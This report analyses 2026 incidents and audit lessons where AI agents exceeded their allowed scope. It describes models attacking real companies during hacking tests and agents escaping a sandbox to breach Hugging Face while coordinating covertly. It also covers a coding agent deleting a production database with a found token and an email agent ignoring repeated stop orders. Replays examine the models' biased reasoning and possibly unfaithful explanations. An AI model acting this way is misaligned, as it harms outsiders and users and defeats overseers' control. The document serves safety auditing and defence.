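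The resampling experiments avoid this problem. As in AISI's replays, researchers restarted the model partway through the original run with edited evidence. Just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, they added details typical of either real or simulated systems. With the realistic details, the share of replays in which the model acknowledged that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of replays, whichever details it saw. If the model had attacked because it sincerely believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have made the attack less common.

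Mythos 5 did respond to stronger evidence. When Anthropic added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated place to upload it instead. In AISI's replays of the later GitHub attack, 16 clarifications made no difference. This may be partly because AISI put its clarifications in a summary of earlier work, while Anthropic put its line in the latest result. In a separate experiment, Anthropic reminded the model that only systems named in its task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when this reminder was the last thing it had read, but in 40% when three of its own turns came in between.

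Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise, because it was reachable from the exercise network and had the right name. Evidence that the business was long established made no difference, and the model still engaged with the company's site in about two-thirds of replays. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted reduced this share to about 23%, and nearly all of the remaining engagement was limited to reading. A direct instruction from the operator reduced it to zero. When the researchers asked the model whether it was authorised, it answered yes 75% of the time, but when they asked who had given permission, it always admitted that nobody had.

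The replays also made the internal model's behaviour less reassuring than Anthropic had first found it. When the model was restarted from the point where it had originally recognised the real company and withdrawn, it did both again within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. If each stretch of ten actions had the same independent chance of ending in withdrawal, the model would have continued for roughly 180 more actions on average. Anthropic does not know whether the chances are independent, and if they are not, the model might have continued indefinitely.

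Replays of this kind are limited because they begin in the middle of a run, so a model may continue partly because the record already shows it misbehaving. Another Claude model also supplied many of the simulated responses, and language models did most of the grading. Anthropic used tools meant to read a model's internal state, which gave some sign that Mythos 5 had doubts it did not express. The company considers that evidence weak because the tools can produce false explanations. The evidence for biased reasoning is mainly the difference between conditions, which is less affected by a grader's errors. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, has agreed to investigate the incidents separately.

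### Simulated versions of the incidents

A handful of incidents is too few to estimate how often a model behaves this way, so Anthropic built simulated exercises that could be solved only by going outside the stated scope. The researchers counted a run as severely harmful if the model did something such as faking an identity, planting malicious software, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. Across 150 runs, Mythos 5's rate of severe harm was 82%. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, had lower rates of 31% and 33%. Sonnet 5 had the lowest, at 12%.

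The percentages are hard to interpret as forecasts because an automated auditor, itself a language model, ran the simulation and actively tried to provoke bad behaviour. In every harmful run, the model being tested had also expressed the correct belief that the situation was at least partly fake. Attacking only targets it correctly believes are simulated is less alarming than attacking real companies. But Mythos 5 had also called the environment simulated when it was real, so its stated belief is poor protection against real attacks.

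In AISI's simulations of the same three models, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in most runs, but the two newer models almost never did. AISI counted a narrower kind of misconduct, which probably explains some of the gap between its figures and Anthropic's. Mythos 5 behaved far worse than its successors in both sets of tests, but the successors' rates of misconduct differ so widely between the two that neither rate would be a safe basis for giving them open internet access.

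### Why the access existed and why the model used it

The July and September accounts are compatible. The misconfiguration explains why a route to the internet existed, while the models' reasoning and recklessness help explain why they used it to attack strangers. In September, Anthropic still named a configuration error as the proximate cause and held that the incidents would not have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended. It added that there was a second failure, in the models' behaviour, which its own tests before release had missed.

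Mythos 5 had internet access at AISI because staff had decided to provide it, and in Irregular's environment because of a mistake. In both places it tried to get malicious code onto systems belonging to people outside the exercise, and continued despite evidence that its targets were real. Whether access was deliberate therefore does little to predict how this model would use it. Equally, the finding of biased reasoning does not mean the network in Irregular's environment was left open on purpose.

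Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with a few exercises designed to teach the model to accept failure when it met a legitimate obstacle. The company was unsure of the exercises' quality and suspected that they made the model lazy. Employees found the version without them much more usable, so Anthropic released that one. It now considers removing the exercises a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour, though it has not found a single root cause. In a later experiment, a version trained with a wider set of such exercises averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, while the released model averaged 4.1.

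In Sharkey and colleagues' framework, a training design audit would examine that choice, and AI system evaluations would examine the model's resulting behaviour. Auditors of Irregular's network could have found the open connection without knowing how Mythos 5 had been trained, but they could not have predicted which model would abuse the connection.

Closing the network is also a less complete fix when the model tends to cross boundaries, because a model that readily uses access left open by mistake may also try to get around a block. In further simulations of ordinary programming work, Anthropic set tasks that a model could finish only by probing or breaking out of its sandbox. Mythos 5 tried this in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15%, and Mythos 5.1 in none.

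The accident affected the models' behaviour in one respect, because nobody writes rules for a connection they don't know about. The prompts stated that there was no internet access, but none specified which systems were in scope. Anthropic thinks clear limits would probably have kept its models off the internet. The replays with Opus 4.7 support this at least for that model, which stopped when the operator prohibited the attack. AISI could have set such limits on the access it had granted. In Irregular's environment, no one had reason to write a rule about the internet specifically, so only a general list of permitted targets could have kept the models off it.

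Two of the models also had no way to give up. The early Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task after losing its target, but a misconfiguration in Anthropic's harness prevented this, and it tried seven more times during the run. The internal research model had also lost its target. When researchers replayed that moment and offered it a command for ending the task without penalty, it abandoned the task within four turns every time. As with AISI's faulty prompts, the excess access was more dangerous because the agent lacked other access it needed.

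### OpenAI, Meta and Google

The problem in the test environment also affected other developers' models. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August that Irregular had notified it of an incident six days earlier. As with the Claude models, a misconfiguration had given OpenAI's models internet access although they had been told they had none. In one test, a model broke into a real website whose domain matched the name of the fictional target. It exploited a basic flaw, then found and used credentials to operate the site. Irregular had found no effects beyond the site's own data when OpenAI published its account.

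OpenAI described this incident alongside its model's two out-of-scope actions at AISI, where the internet access was intentional. Two days later, Meta acknowledged that one of its models had similarly exploited a flaw in a third party's service, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026). Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) also connects the Meta incident to Irregular.

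Google's Gemini broke into three companies' systems in May, but this became public only in September, when the *Wall Street Journal* reported the incidents and Google then confirmed them on the 18th. The vendor was again Irregular. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports an Irregular spokesperson's confirmation that the same security issues had caused the incidents with other developers' models. Irregular told the *Journal* that Gemini was not supposed to be able to get online.

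The fictional company in Gemini's exercise shared its name with a real one. In one case the model guessed passwords until it got in, and in the other two it used credentials it had found in a public repository. Heather Adkins, Google's vice-president of security engineering, said the model thought the three websites were within the scope of its test and stopped each time it realised that a site belonged to a real company (The Straits Times, *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI*, 2026). It reportedly took no information (Kerns, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, 2026).

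Gemini stopped, which is better than what Opus 4.7 did, but the same kind of observation first reassured Anthropic about its internal model. Three cases of a model stopping do not show that it would stop reliably. Adkins' account of what Gemini thought should also be read with the caution that Anthropic learned to apply to Claude's own explanations.

Irregular argues that the shared-name incident shows nothing notable about any particular model, because the real site lacked common protections and most frontier models could easily have exploited it. Cases from other developers partly support this. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all mistook a real company for a fictional one with the same name, so one developer's training cannot be the whole explanation. The argument is weaker for Mythos 5's package on PyPI, because that took a long series of deliberate steps, and later Claude models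 were much less willing to take comparable steps in simulation.

### How a vendor boundary hides an open connection

When a developer tests a model on its own network, it controls both the model and the test environment. Anthropic and Irregular divided these responsibilities. Anthropic supplied the model, removed the safeguards and wrote in the prompt that there was no internet access. Irregular built the environment, so Anthropic did not control whether that statement was true, and the model had no reliable way to check it.

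Each company had some reason to suppose that the other had dealt with the danger. A developer can easily assume that a specialist in hacking tests has isolated its test environment from the internet, while a specialist whose customers want different set-ups can assume that a customer will say when the internet must be off. Irregular considers controlled internet access "at times critical" for realistic tests, so a connection would not necessarily have looked wrong to its staff. Both companies could therefore do their own part as they understood it and still leave nobody responsible for checking the connection.

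Ordinary use would not have revealed the gap, as Saltzer and Schroeder's argument for fail-safe defaults would predict. According to Irregular, incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. Customers typically wanted results within 48 to 72 hours. The logs were full of attacks because attacking was the task, so the misuse looked like normal work.

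The evidence was also split between companies. The early Opus 4.6 went outside its exercise in January, other Claude incidents began as early as April, and Gemini's happened in May, but the developers learned of the problem only in July. During its attack, Opus 4.7 found user accounts with names such as "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other AI instances had left behind. A developer looking at a single run could take these accounts for an oddity, but someone comparing incidents across Irregular's customers would have had reason to suspect a shared fault.

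Anthropic is approaching the fixes as if the responsibility were its own, and it now sets requirements for partners that run its unreleased models without cyber safeguards. OpenAI promised to review how it agrees on a test's scope with outside evaluators and how it handles requests for internet access. Irregular plans to recheck its fictional names before each run, because people register new domains all the time. According to Semafor, Irregular has also cut off internet access for every model it tests until it has a new process for containing them.

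Written agreements would help with the part of the problem that came from misunderstanding. If both companies had to sign a statement that a test was offline, an employee who expected it to be online could object. But the statement could still be wrong about the network, so to find a faulty setting, someone has to try to reach the internet from inside the exercise, including from the machines the agent is supposed to capture.

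## Access obtained through an unknown flaw: OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

In early July 2026, that check would have shown no open connection in OpenAI's own test environment. The models there got online by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for much of the industry. The incident prompted Anthropic to search its own records.

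Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI agent system had entered part of the company's production infrastructure. The system had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets. The company did not yet know which AI model was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents were its own. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

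The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, the agent has to exploit a specified flaw in a piece of software to retrieve hidden data. OpenAI had switched off its cyber classifiers, as AISI and Anthropic had in their tests. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software through an internal OpenAI package service, which could fetch packages from the internet. The agents exploited an unknown flaw in this service to get online, then used leaked credentials and further flaws to enter Hugging Face's production systems.

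OpenAI's models ran code on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories, according to the company's technical report. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, eleven days after the models got online.

### Access that the agents acquired

OpenAI had approved the package service because some tasks required extra software, but nobody had approved internet access. Unlike in Irregular's environment, nobody had left a path to the internet open. The agents opened one themselves, so this was acquired access. The incident also involved access granted on purpose and access exposed by accident.

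| Access | How the agents came to have it | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Installing software packages | OpenAI approved it | intentional grant |
| Leaving messages for one another in the package service | Package permissions allowed it, though nobody had meant them to | accidental exposure |
| The open internet | They exploited an unknown flaw in the package service | acquired access |
| Hugging Face users' accounts | Once online, they found working credentials in a public dataset | accidental exposure, by the users |
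| Hugging Face's production systems | They exploited flaws in how the company processed datasets | acquired access |

When one agent gains access, it can create an exposure that later agents use. On 19 July, agents running a different internal OpenAI model found key material that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the package service, and used it to regain administrator rights there. An auditor who examined the service that day would have found an exposed key but would have needed the service's history to learn that an agent had put it there.

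Sharkey and colleagues imagined a very capable system that starts with a single terminal and gains internet access by persuading the researchers who use it. OpenAI's agents did something similar by technical means. They started with permission to install packages and ended with administrator-level access in another company's systems. But the thought experiment involved one system, while OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents at once.

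The number of agents made a difference, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' transcripts and messages. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the package service, although OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. To post a message, an agent needed only the minimal permissions for installing packages. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

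METR concluded that the group did several things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have done, even if it ran for a very long time. If so, the access an agent can obtain depends partly on how many other agents share a service with it, and a sandbox test of a single agent would underestimate the danger. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts and warn that it may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated, so the message count is more reliable than the judgement about what a lone agent could have done.

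The agents' instructions provided little protection, so containment depended almost entirely on the sandbox. The instructions allowed each agent to use only the specified flaw in its target, and METR found that agents often recognised the attack on Hugging Face as out of scope but continued anyway. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Opus 4.7, by contrast, had assumed that the company it attacked was part of its exercise. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined in. METR found no case in which an agent tried to alert a human.

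### The case for a security failure

Sharkey and colleagues assign break-outs to security audits, treating any flaw in a sandbox as a security failure. On this view, "unintentional" covers this incident and a security audit should deal with it. The advantage is that the problem goes to people who can fix it, since a deployment auditor reading a list of approved tools would have seen a package service and had no way to know it was vulnerable.

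When OpenAI reviewed the package service after the incident, its models identified further vulnerabilities. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) notes that the vendor's release notes list eight separate vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI, presumably including ones the agents had used. A security audit that used the same models on the service beforehand might have found some of these previously unknown flaws.

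A conventional security audit could have caught two of the other weaknesses, although neither provided the route to Hugging Face. Many agents shared one credential for the package service until early July. When agents moved deeper into OpenAI's own infrastructure on 19 July, they used an operating-system flaw that was already public.

However, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes this sandbox as having been "tested and validated" before the agents got out. A better test might also have fallen short, because an audit that found and fixed five of the eight vulnerabilities would have left three. Security auditors can report how hard they tried to break a sandbox and how capable their tools were, but they cannot promise that a stronger model, or a thousand copies of it working for days, will also fail to break it. Some risk remains even after a good audit,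 and somebody has to decide whether to accept it.

### The case for an accepted risk

The opposing view is that whoever approved the test accepted that risk, so a deployment audit should have weighed it. The auditors would have started by assuming the sandbox had failed, then asked what the agents could reach and how soon anyone would notice.

OpenAI had few safeguards if the sandbox failed. The package service had its own internet connection, so compromising it was enough to get online. A fixed copy of the necessary packages on an offline server might have been enough for many of the same tasks. OpenAI had monitors that checked models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not use them on these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too favorable, because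 OpenAI improved its monitoring with hindsight from the incident.

The need for realistic measurements explains only some of these gaps, such as the missing classifiers, which Anthropic's tests also lacked. Including OpenAI's usual product instructions and surrounding software might also have distorted the results, since in a later experiment they reduced the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of up to 100 or more. But a monitor can read an agent's reasoning without changing what the agent can do, so leaving it off did not make the results more accurate.

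The tasks were another warning sign. There were 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and METR cites an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that roughly 30–40% of the targets cannot be exploited in the intended way. Those 198 tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A reviewer who knew that many tasks might be impossible, and that the agents could work on them for days, would have had reason to expect the agents to try other approaches.

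However, any sandbox may contain an unknown flaw, so anyone who runs a model in one accepts some risk of a break-out. If accepting that risk made the resulting access intentional, no break-out could be an accident, and the distinction between the two audits would no longer be useful. Responsibility has to depend on what the people approving the test knew, or could have found out, about how likely the sandbox was to fail.

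The events before the July test matter for this reason. OpenAI's technical report gives the sequence:

- On 26 May, agents in a training run got online through the package service. Around the same time, an internal team noticed an agent using a message board and some instances of disallowed internet access.
- On 27 June, security staff traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run that was using the service as a message board and a way into the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.
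- On 4 July, the agents' heavy use made the service fail. Staff then discovered that someone had gained administrator control of it, took it offline and rebuilt it with the known flaw blocked.
- On 7 July, cyber evaluations resumed. Agents were online again the next day, through a different flaw.

When OpenAI restarted the evaluations, nobody there knew about the flaw that the agents would use next. But people at the company had seen agents search this service for weaknesses and find them. Blocking one flaw did not change that tendency, and the restart gave the agents access to the service again.

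OpenAI says that the leaders handling the July response did not know about the message board or understand the significance of the agents' communication. Their ignorance makes the decision less blameworthy, but it is also a reason for a deployment audit, which could have shown the reports from May and June to whoever approved the restart. The July escape was a security failure that followed a poor deployment decision. The evidence for a similar mistake before the first escape, in May, is much weaker. An agent had tried and failed to get online through the service on 8 May, but nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that staff noticed at the time, so the May escape looks like a security failure alone.

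Nobody at OpenAI wanted the agents to have internet access, so "unintentional" describes that access accurately, but it doesn't cover the decision to rely on a sandbox whose main supporting service had just failed. Acquired access needs its own category because it requires both a security audit and a deployment audit. Security auditors have to look for the flaws and estimate how hard the sandbox is to break. Deployment auditors have to decide whether the sandbox is secure enough for a particular model, number of copies and set of tasks. They also have to consider outsiders such as Hugging Face, which bore much of the harm and had no say in the decision.

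METR did not assess how much difference better safeguards would have made, because that was outside the scope of its investigation. The evidence on monitoring and product instructions comes from OpenAI's own experiments.

### Which models may now run where

OpenAI first withdrew the models that had caused the most trouble. It deactivated and encrypted the research model, and by 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work with its model family. Six days later it found and shut down one more saved version. It also stopped training and running models derived from the research model. ExploitGym stayed blocked, and even lower-risk cyber evaluations needed new clearance to resume.

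OpenAI has also limited what its remaining models can reach. It now bars high-risk workloads from direct or indirect internet access, although some may use a service that supplies stored copies of online material. The ban on indirect access matters because the July agents had no direct connection but used a service that had one. Reviewers must therefore trace what each approved service can reach, as Saltzer and Schroeder did with their question about O'Hara and file X. High-risk code must also run in a virtual machine behind two separate layers of network isolation, so one unknown flaw should no longer be enough to get past both.

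OpenAI now bases its monitoring requirements on a model's capability. It requires monitoring of written reasoning in all tool-using evaluations and reinforcement learning (training by reward) for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the stronger Astra class, the requirement covers every use of the model with tools. This avoids the problem AISI had, where an approval for earlier models carried over to more capable ones. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Pausing is therefore now the default, whereas on 27 June the on-call staff let a run continue because they saw no need to stop it.

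A capability threshold could still miss some of the danger. The research model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. METR attributes about 95% of the agents in the attack to the research model and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol. Readers cannot tell from these shares how readily each model joined, because OpenAI has not published how many agents of each it ran. Even so, the shares are a reason for reviewers to consider what a model's training has rewarded, as well as how capable it is, before deciding where it may run.

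## A found credential with broad rights: the PocketOS database deletion

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. The agent was doing routine programming work in a commercial product, under written safety rules, whereas the agents at AISI, Irregular and OpenAI had been attempting hacking exercises with some of their safeguards switched off.

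The agent was Cursor, a programming tool made by Anysphere, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS rented its servers and storage from Railway, a cloud provider. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, posted the fullest account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was working in staging, a rehearsal copy of the company's systems, when it ran into a credential that did not match. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, the storage unit that holds a service's data on Railway.

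To do that it needed an API token, a string of characters that gives a program access to an account, much like a password. It found one in a file unrelated to its task and sent Railway a single deletion request. The volume held the production database, the one customers were using. According to Crane, the request deleted the database and its backups in nine seconds.

The newest backup PocketOS could still restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that no longer had any record of these customers, and Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

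When Crane asked the agent to explain, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. That is plausible, but given Anthropic's experience with Claude's explanations of the July incidents, it may not be an accurate record of the model's reasoning. Neither Crane nor Railway has explained how the agent came to put the production volume's identifier in its request.

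### Whose token it was, and what it could do

The agent found a Railway token that belonged to PocketOS. Crane writes that he created it to add and remove web addresses for the company's services through Railway's command-line tool. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, a Railway employee, confirms in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the token was on the user's own machine. Later retellings get the credential wrong. For example, Smith (2026) writes in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* that the agent found a key for AWS, Amazon's cloud service.

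The two sides disagree about why the token was so powerful. Crane says Railway never warned him that a token made for web addresses could also delete volumes, and that every Railway token is "effectively root", with an administrator's unlimited rights. Abdelwahab replies that Crane's token had account-wide access, the broadest kind, and that narrower kinds existed. But he concedes that Railway had not made the right choice obvious, and that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work required.

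Railway's *Public API* documentation supports part of each account. A project token works in only one environment, such as staging, so Crane was wrong that tokens could not be limited by environment. But Railway's three types of API token differ only in which resources they can access, and none is limited to particular operations, such as managing web addresses. The addresses probably belonged to PocketOS's live services. If so, the narrowest token for the job would have been a production token, which could probably have deleted the production volume too.

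Railway had recovered the data by the end of the weekend. Crane had believed the backups were gone, because Railway kept them in the same volume as the data and warned in its *Backups* documentation that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". According to Abdelwahab, the deletion spread to the backups and made them look unavailable in the customer's dashboard, but Railway also kept disaster copies at another site. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News the recovery took 30 minutes once he was in touch with Crane. If so, most of the outage was spent reaching someone who could restore the data.

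### How the access fitted together

The agent could delete the database only because five separate conditions held at once.

| Condition | Kind | Check that would have found it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent could read files and run commands | intentional grant | review of the agent's permissions |
| A working token lay in a file it could read | accidental exposure | scan for stored secrets |
| The token could delete volumes, although its job was managing web addresses | broad rights by default, which the customer had not understood | review of credential scope |
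| Railway's API deleted the volume at once, without confirmation | missing guardrail | test of whether destructive calls need approval |
| The same request removed the customer's backups | design choice by the provider | trial deletion and restore |

A coding agent has to read files and run commands, so a reviewer would have had little reason to object to either permission. The reviewer would have needed to check what else those permissions gave access to on that machine. Crane does not say whether his settings required him to approve each command. Approval would have helped only if he had recognised the danger, which might have been easy to miss because the agent sent its request with curl, an ordinary program for contacting web servers.

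*The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes a similar arrangement at another organisation. (CVE is the public catalogue of known software flaws, and an arrangement like this has no entry there because every component is working as designed.) Three developers had switched off approvals because the interruptions slowed their work, and their machines held credentials that could reach production databases. Two of their agents then deleted tables in production. The tables were temporary and the developers meant to rebuild them, so nobody lost anything and the organisation did not treat the deletions as security incidents. The paper warns that a finding of "approvals disabled" is incomplete unless it also records that production is within reach.

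### Finding stored secrets and checking their scope

A secret scanner searches files for strings that match the known format of a provider's keys or look random enough to be passwords. Companies often scan their shared code repositories, but Crane's token was on a local machine, and a repository scan would have missed it if nobody had ever uploaded the file. To protect against a coding agent, the scan has to cover everything the agent can read.

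Somebody also has to act on the result. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that GitGuardian, a company that searches for leaked secrets, had alerted an employee of the AI developer xAI to an exposed key on 2 March 2025, but the key still worked on 30 April. GitGuardian had also found that the key gave access to at least 60 private or customised language models, which scanning the string alone cannot reveal.

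A review of credential scope supplies that missing information. For each credential, the reviewer compares its purpose with what the provider will let its holder do. A reviewer would have learned more by testing Crane's token than by asking Crane, who believed it could only manage web addresses. Railway's documentation includes a harmless test query that returns the user's name and email address, and it fails with workspace and project tokens. If that query had succeeded with Crane's token, the reviewer would have known in seconds that the token covered the whole account.

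The token's extra rights are hard to classify as either granted or exposed. Railway designed account tokens to have full rights and Crane created one, so from Railway's side a customer had authorised the access. But Crane had approved the token only for managing web addresses, so from his side nobody had authorised it to delete volumes. The agent's access to the production volume was more clearly an accidental exposure, because no one had approved its use of the token for anything. The working credentials that OpenAI's agents found in a public dataset were a similar case.

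In a later study, *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) gave small open models limited database accounts and planted an administrator's credential in one of the tables. Qwen3.5-9B used the credential in 20 of the 70 trials where it saw it, and Gemma-4-12B in 4 of 34, mostly after the database had denied them a request. The researchers made this count after seeing their results, and in the one task they had built to test whether agents would use the credential, no agent found it. The models were also far smaller than Opus 4.6. Still, the pattern matches PocketOS, where the agent went looking for a token after meeting an obstacle. Yang and colleagues likewise found that some models turned to higher privileges mainly after setbacks. Restricting an agent's own account therefore achieves little if the agent can get the password to an account with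 broader rights.

### Testing deletion and backups

The previous August, Railway had introduced a 48-hour grace period during which customers could restore a deleted volume with a click, but only if they had deleted it through the dashboard (Railway, 2025). The agent used the API, which still deleted volumes immediately. An auditor who had tested only the dashboard would have wrongly concluded that deletions were reversible. The auditor could have found the gap by creating an empty volume, deleting it through the API and trying to restore it.

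The same trial would have shown what happened to the backups if the auditor had made a backup first. Some customers already knew of the risk. Long before the incident, tlonny asked on Railway's help forum, in *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*, about accidentally wiping the production volume and losing the backups too. Another user replied that there seemed to be no way to prevent it. Crane had not noticed the warning in the documentation, which he described as buried.

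### What a single change would have done

Removing the token from the file would have stopped this deletion, unless the agent had found another credential. A token limited to managing web addresses would also have stopped it, but Railway did not offer one. PocketOS could also have run the agent in a sandbox that contained only the staging files and could contact only staging services. The agent could still have done its assigned job, but it would have had no token to find and no route to the production volume.

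A confirmation step would have worked only if the agent could not complete it alone. Crane asks for such a confirmation and suggests, among other options, typing the volume's name or approving the deletion by text message or email. Typing the name would be the weaker check, because an agent that can send a deletion request can also supply a name. Approval by message would be harder to get around, as long as the agent had no access to the approver's phone or inbox.

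The remaining two changes would have limited the loss without preventing the deletion. With a 48-hour delay in the API, PocketOS could itself have restored the volume as soon as somebody noticed. Daily backups stored separately would have reduced the possible loss from three months of data to about one day.

Experiments support both confirmation and backups. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt reported agent incidents offline, each with a matched version that removed only the cause blamed for the harm. In one incident, for example, a test suite shared a database with a live site, and the matched version used a temporary database instead. Agents built on five current models repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs, depending on the model, but in no more than 1% of runs in the matched versions. The researchers also tested defences taken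 from the incident reports, and the agents caused no harm when the user had to confirm their actions.

Those rates also mean the agents did no harm in most runs, even with the hazard present. A company could therefore work for months with an exposed token and an unprotected API and take the lack of trouble as proof that its setup was safe.

Kaya and colleagues tested backups by using scripts to apply 22 common mistakes to four types of database. Each vendor's recommended minimum backup arrangement recovered every tracked row that was lost. In their trials with live agents, however, a backup stored beside the data was itself easily lost. Of 392 trials with lasting losses, 215 lost only a backup copy of the orders table. In one of the tasks that led to these losses, the agent was told to remove everything not on a list, and the list left out the backup.

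Written rules were the weakest protection. Crane had put safety rules in his project, and Cursor had its own instructions against destructive actions, but the agent could ignore both. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026), which analyses AI-related losses for insurers, concludes that no enforceable boundary kept the agent from gaining and using the ability to delete. Kaya and colleagues compare PocketOS with two earlier deletions by coding agents, at SaaStr and DataTalks.Club. In all three cases, instructions failed and the data was recovered from a layer the agent could not reach.

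### Blame and repairs

Any one of several changes would have prevented the loss, so everyone involved could blame someone else's failure. Crane blamed Cursor for advertising guardrails that did not work, and Railway for its tokens, its API and its backups. He considered Railway's faults arguably worse because they affected all its customers. He defended storing the token by saying he would never have kept it if he had known what it could do.

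Many readers thought the fault was his. Baba Aissa (2026) used one such verdict as a headline, *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* ("It's entirely this guy's fault"). In sungkhum's thread on Railway's forum, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, one reply said other customers should be fine if they did not leave a production key "in a random file", but also called the scope of Railway's tokens "pretty dangerous". Both criticisms are fair, since the exposed file and the excessive rights were separate problems and the agent needed both to delete the database.

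Cooper called the agent a "rogue customer AI" to which the customer had granted a token with full permissions, but he also acknowledged that it had used an old part of the API that lacked delayed deletion. ABC News asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, and Tom's Hardware reported in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) that it had seen no statement from either company after the data was recovered. Crane told ABC News, "I thought we were protected," but he went on using AI tools.

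Within days, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to the API (*Changelog #0288*, 2026), and it now also delays the deletion of backups. Railway instructs AI agents to choose the narrowest token that will do the job and never to write one into source code. Its instructions also describe how agents can connect through the user's browser, which leaves no token file behind. Connecting this way would have removed the exposure at PocketOS if nobody had left an older token on the machine.

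Other weaknesses remain. As of December 2026, an account token still permits every action its owner could take, so the agent could have done other kinds of damage with the same token. Railway's documentation still warns that wiping a volume, which empties it without deleting it, destroys its backups. In May, muckenhammer-create reported losing production data on the forum (*Production Data Loss*, 2026), and the reply offered the 48-hour recovery for a deleted volume but not for a wiped one. Railway's guide to database backups now recommends that customers also keep copies under their own control. Those copies would survive a wipe, as long as the agent could not find their credentials too.

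## Broad user permissions and exposed control panels: OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that people run on their own computers and connect to their email, calendars, files and messaging apps. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025 as Clawdbot. He renamed it Moltbot on 27 January 2026, after Anthropic raised trademark concerns, and OpenClaw a few days later. By May it was the sixth most-starred project on GitHub, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026).

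Unlike the PocketOS agent, which found a token that nobody had meant it to use, OpenClaw gets its credentials from its users, because it can do little for them otherwise. It needs a key for the language model behind it, logins for the user's accounts, access to local files and often third-party plug-ins. The user sends a request, perhaps over WhatsApp, and the agent carries it out by running commands on the machine. By default, it runs those commands without asking for approval if it serves a single trusted user. OpenClaw's documentation calls this "intentional UX [user experience], not a vulnerability by itself."

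Users grant all this access on purpose. It can go wrong if the agent misuses it or if a stranger gets control of the agent. Both happened, or nearly happened, within a few weeks of OpenClaw becoming popular.

### An inbox deleted against instructions

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, was using OpenClaw to sort her email. The agent had worked well on a test inbox for weeks before she gave it access to her real one, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. In posts that Willison (2026) reproduces, she said she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don’t action until I tell you to". The agent started deleting mail in bulk anyway.

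Yue's screenshot shows one command with a comment about trashing everything older than 15 February that was not on the agent's keep list. She asked the agent what it was doing, then told it three times in three minutes to stop. It carried on, and she had to run to its host computer to halt it.

Yue blamed compaction, in which agent software replaces a long history with a summary. Her real inbox was big enough to trigger it, and she concluded that the summary had dropped her instruction. If so, the weeks of good behaviour on the small inbox were weak evidence of how the agent would behave on the real one, because the small inbox had never triggered compaction. *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that she called this a "rookie mistake".

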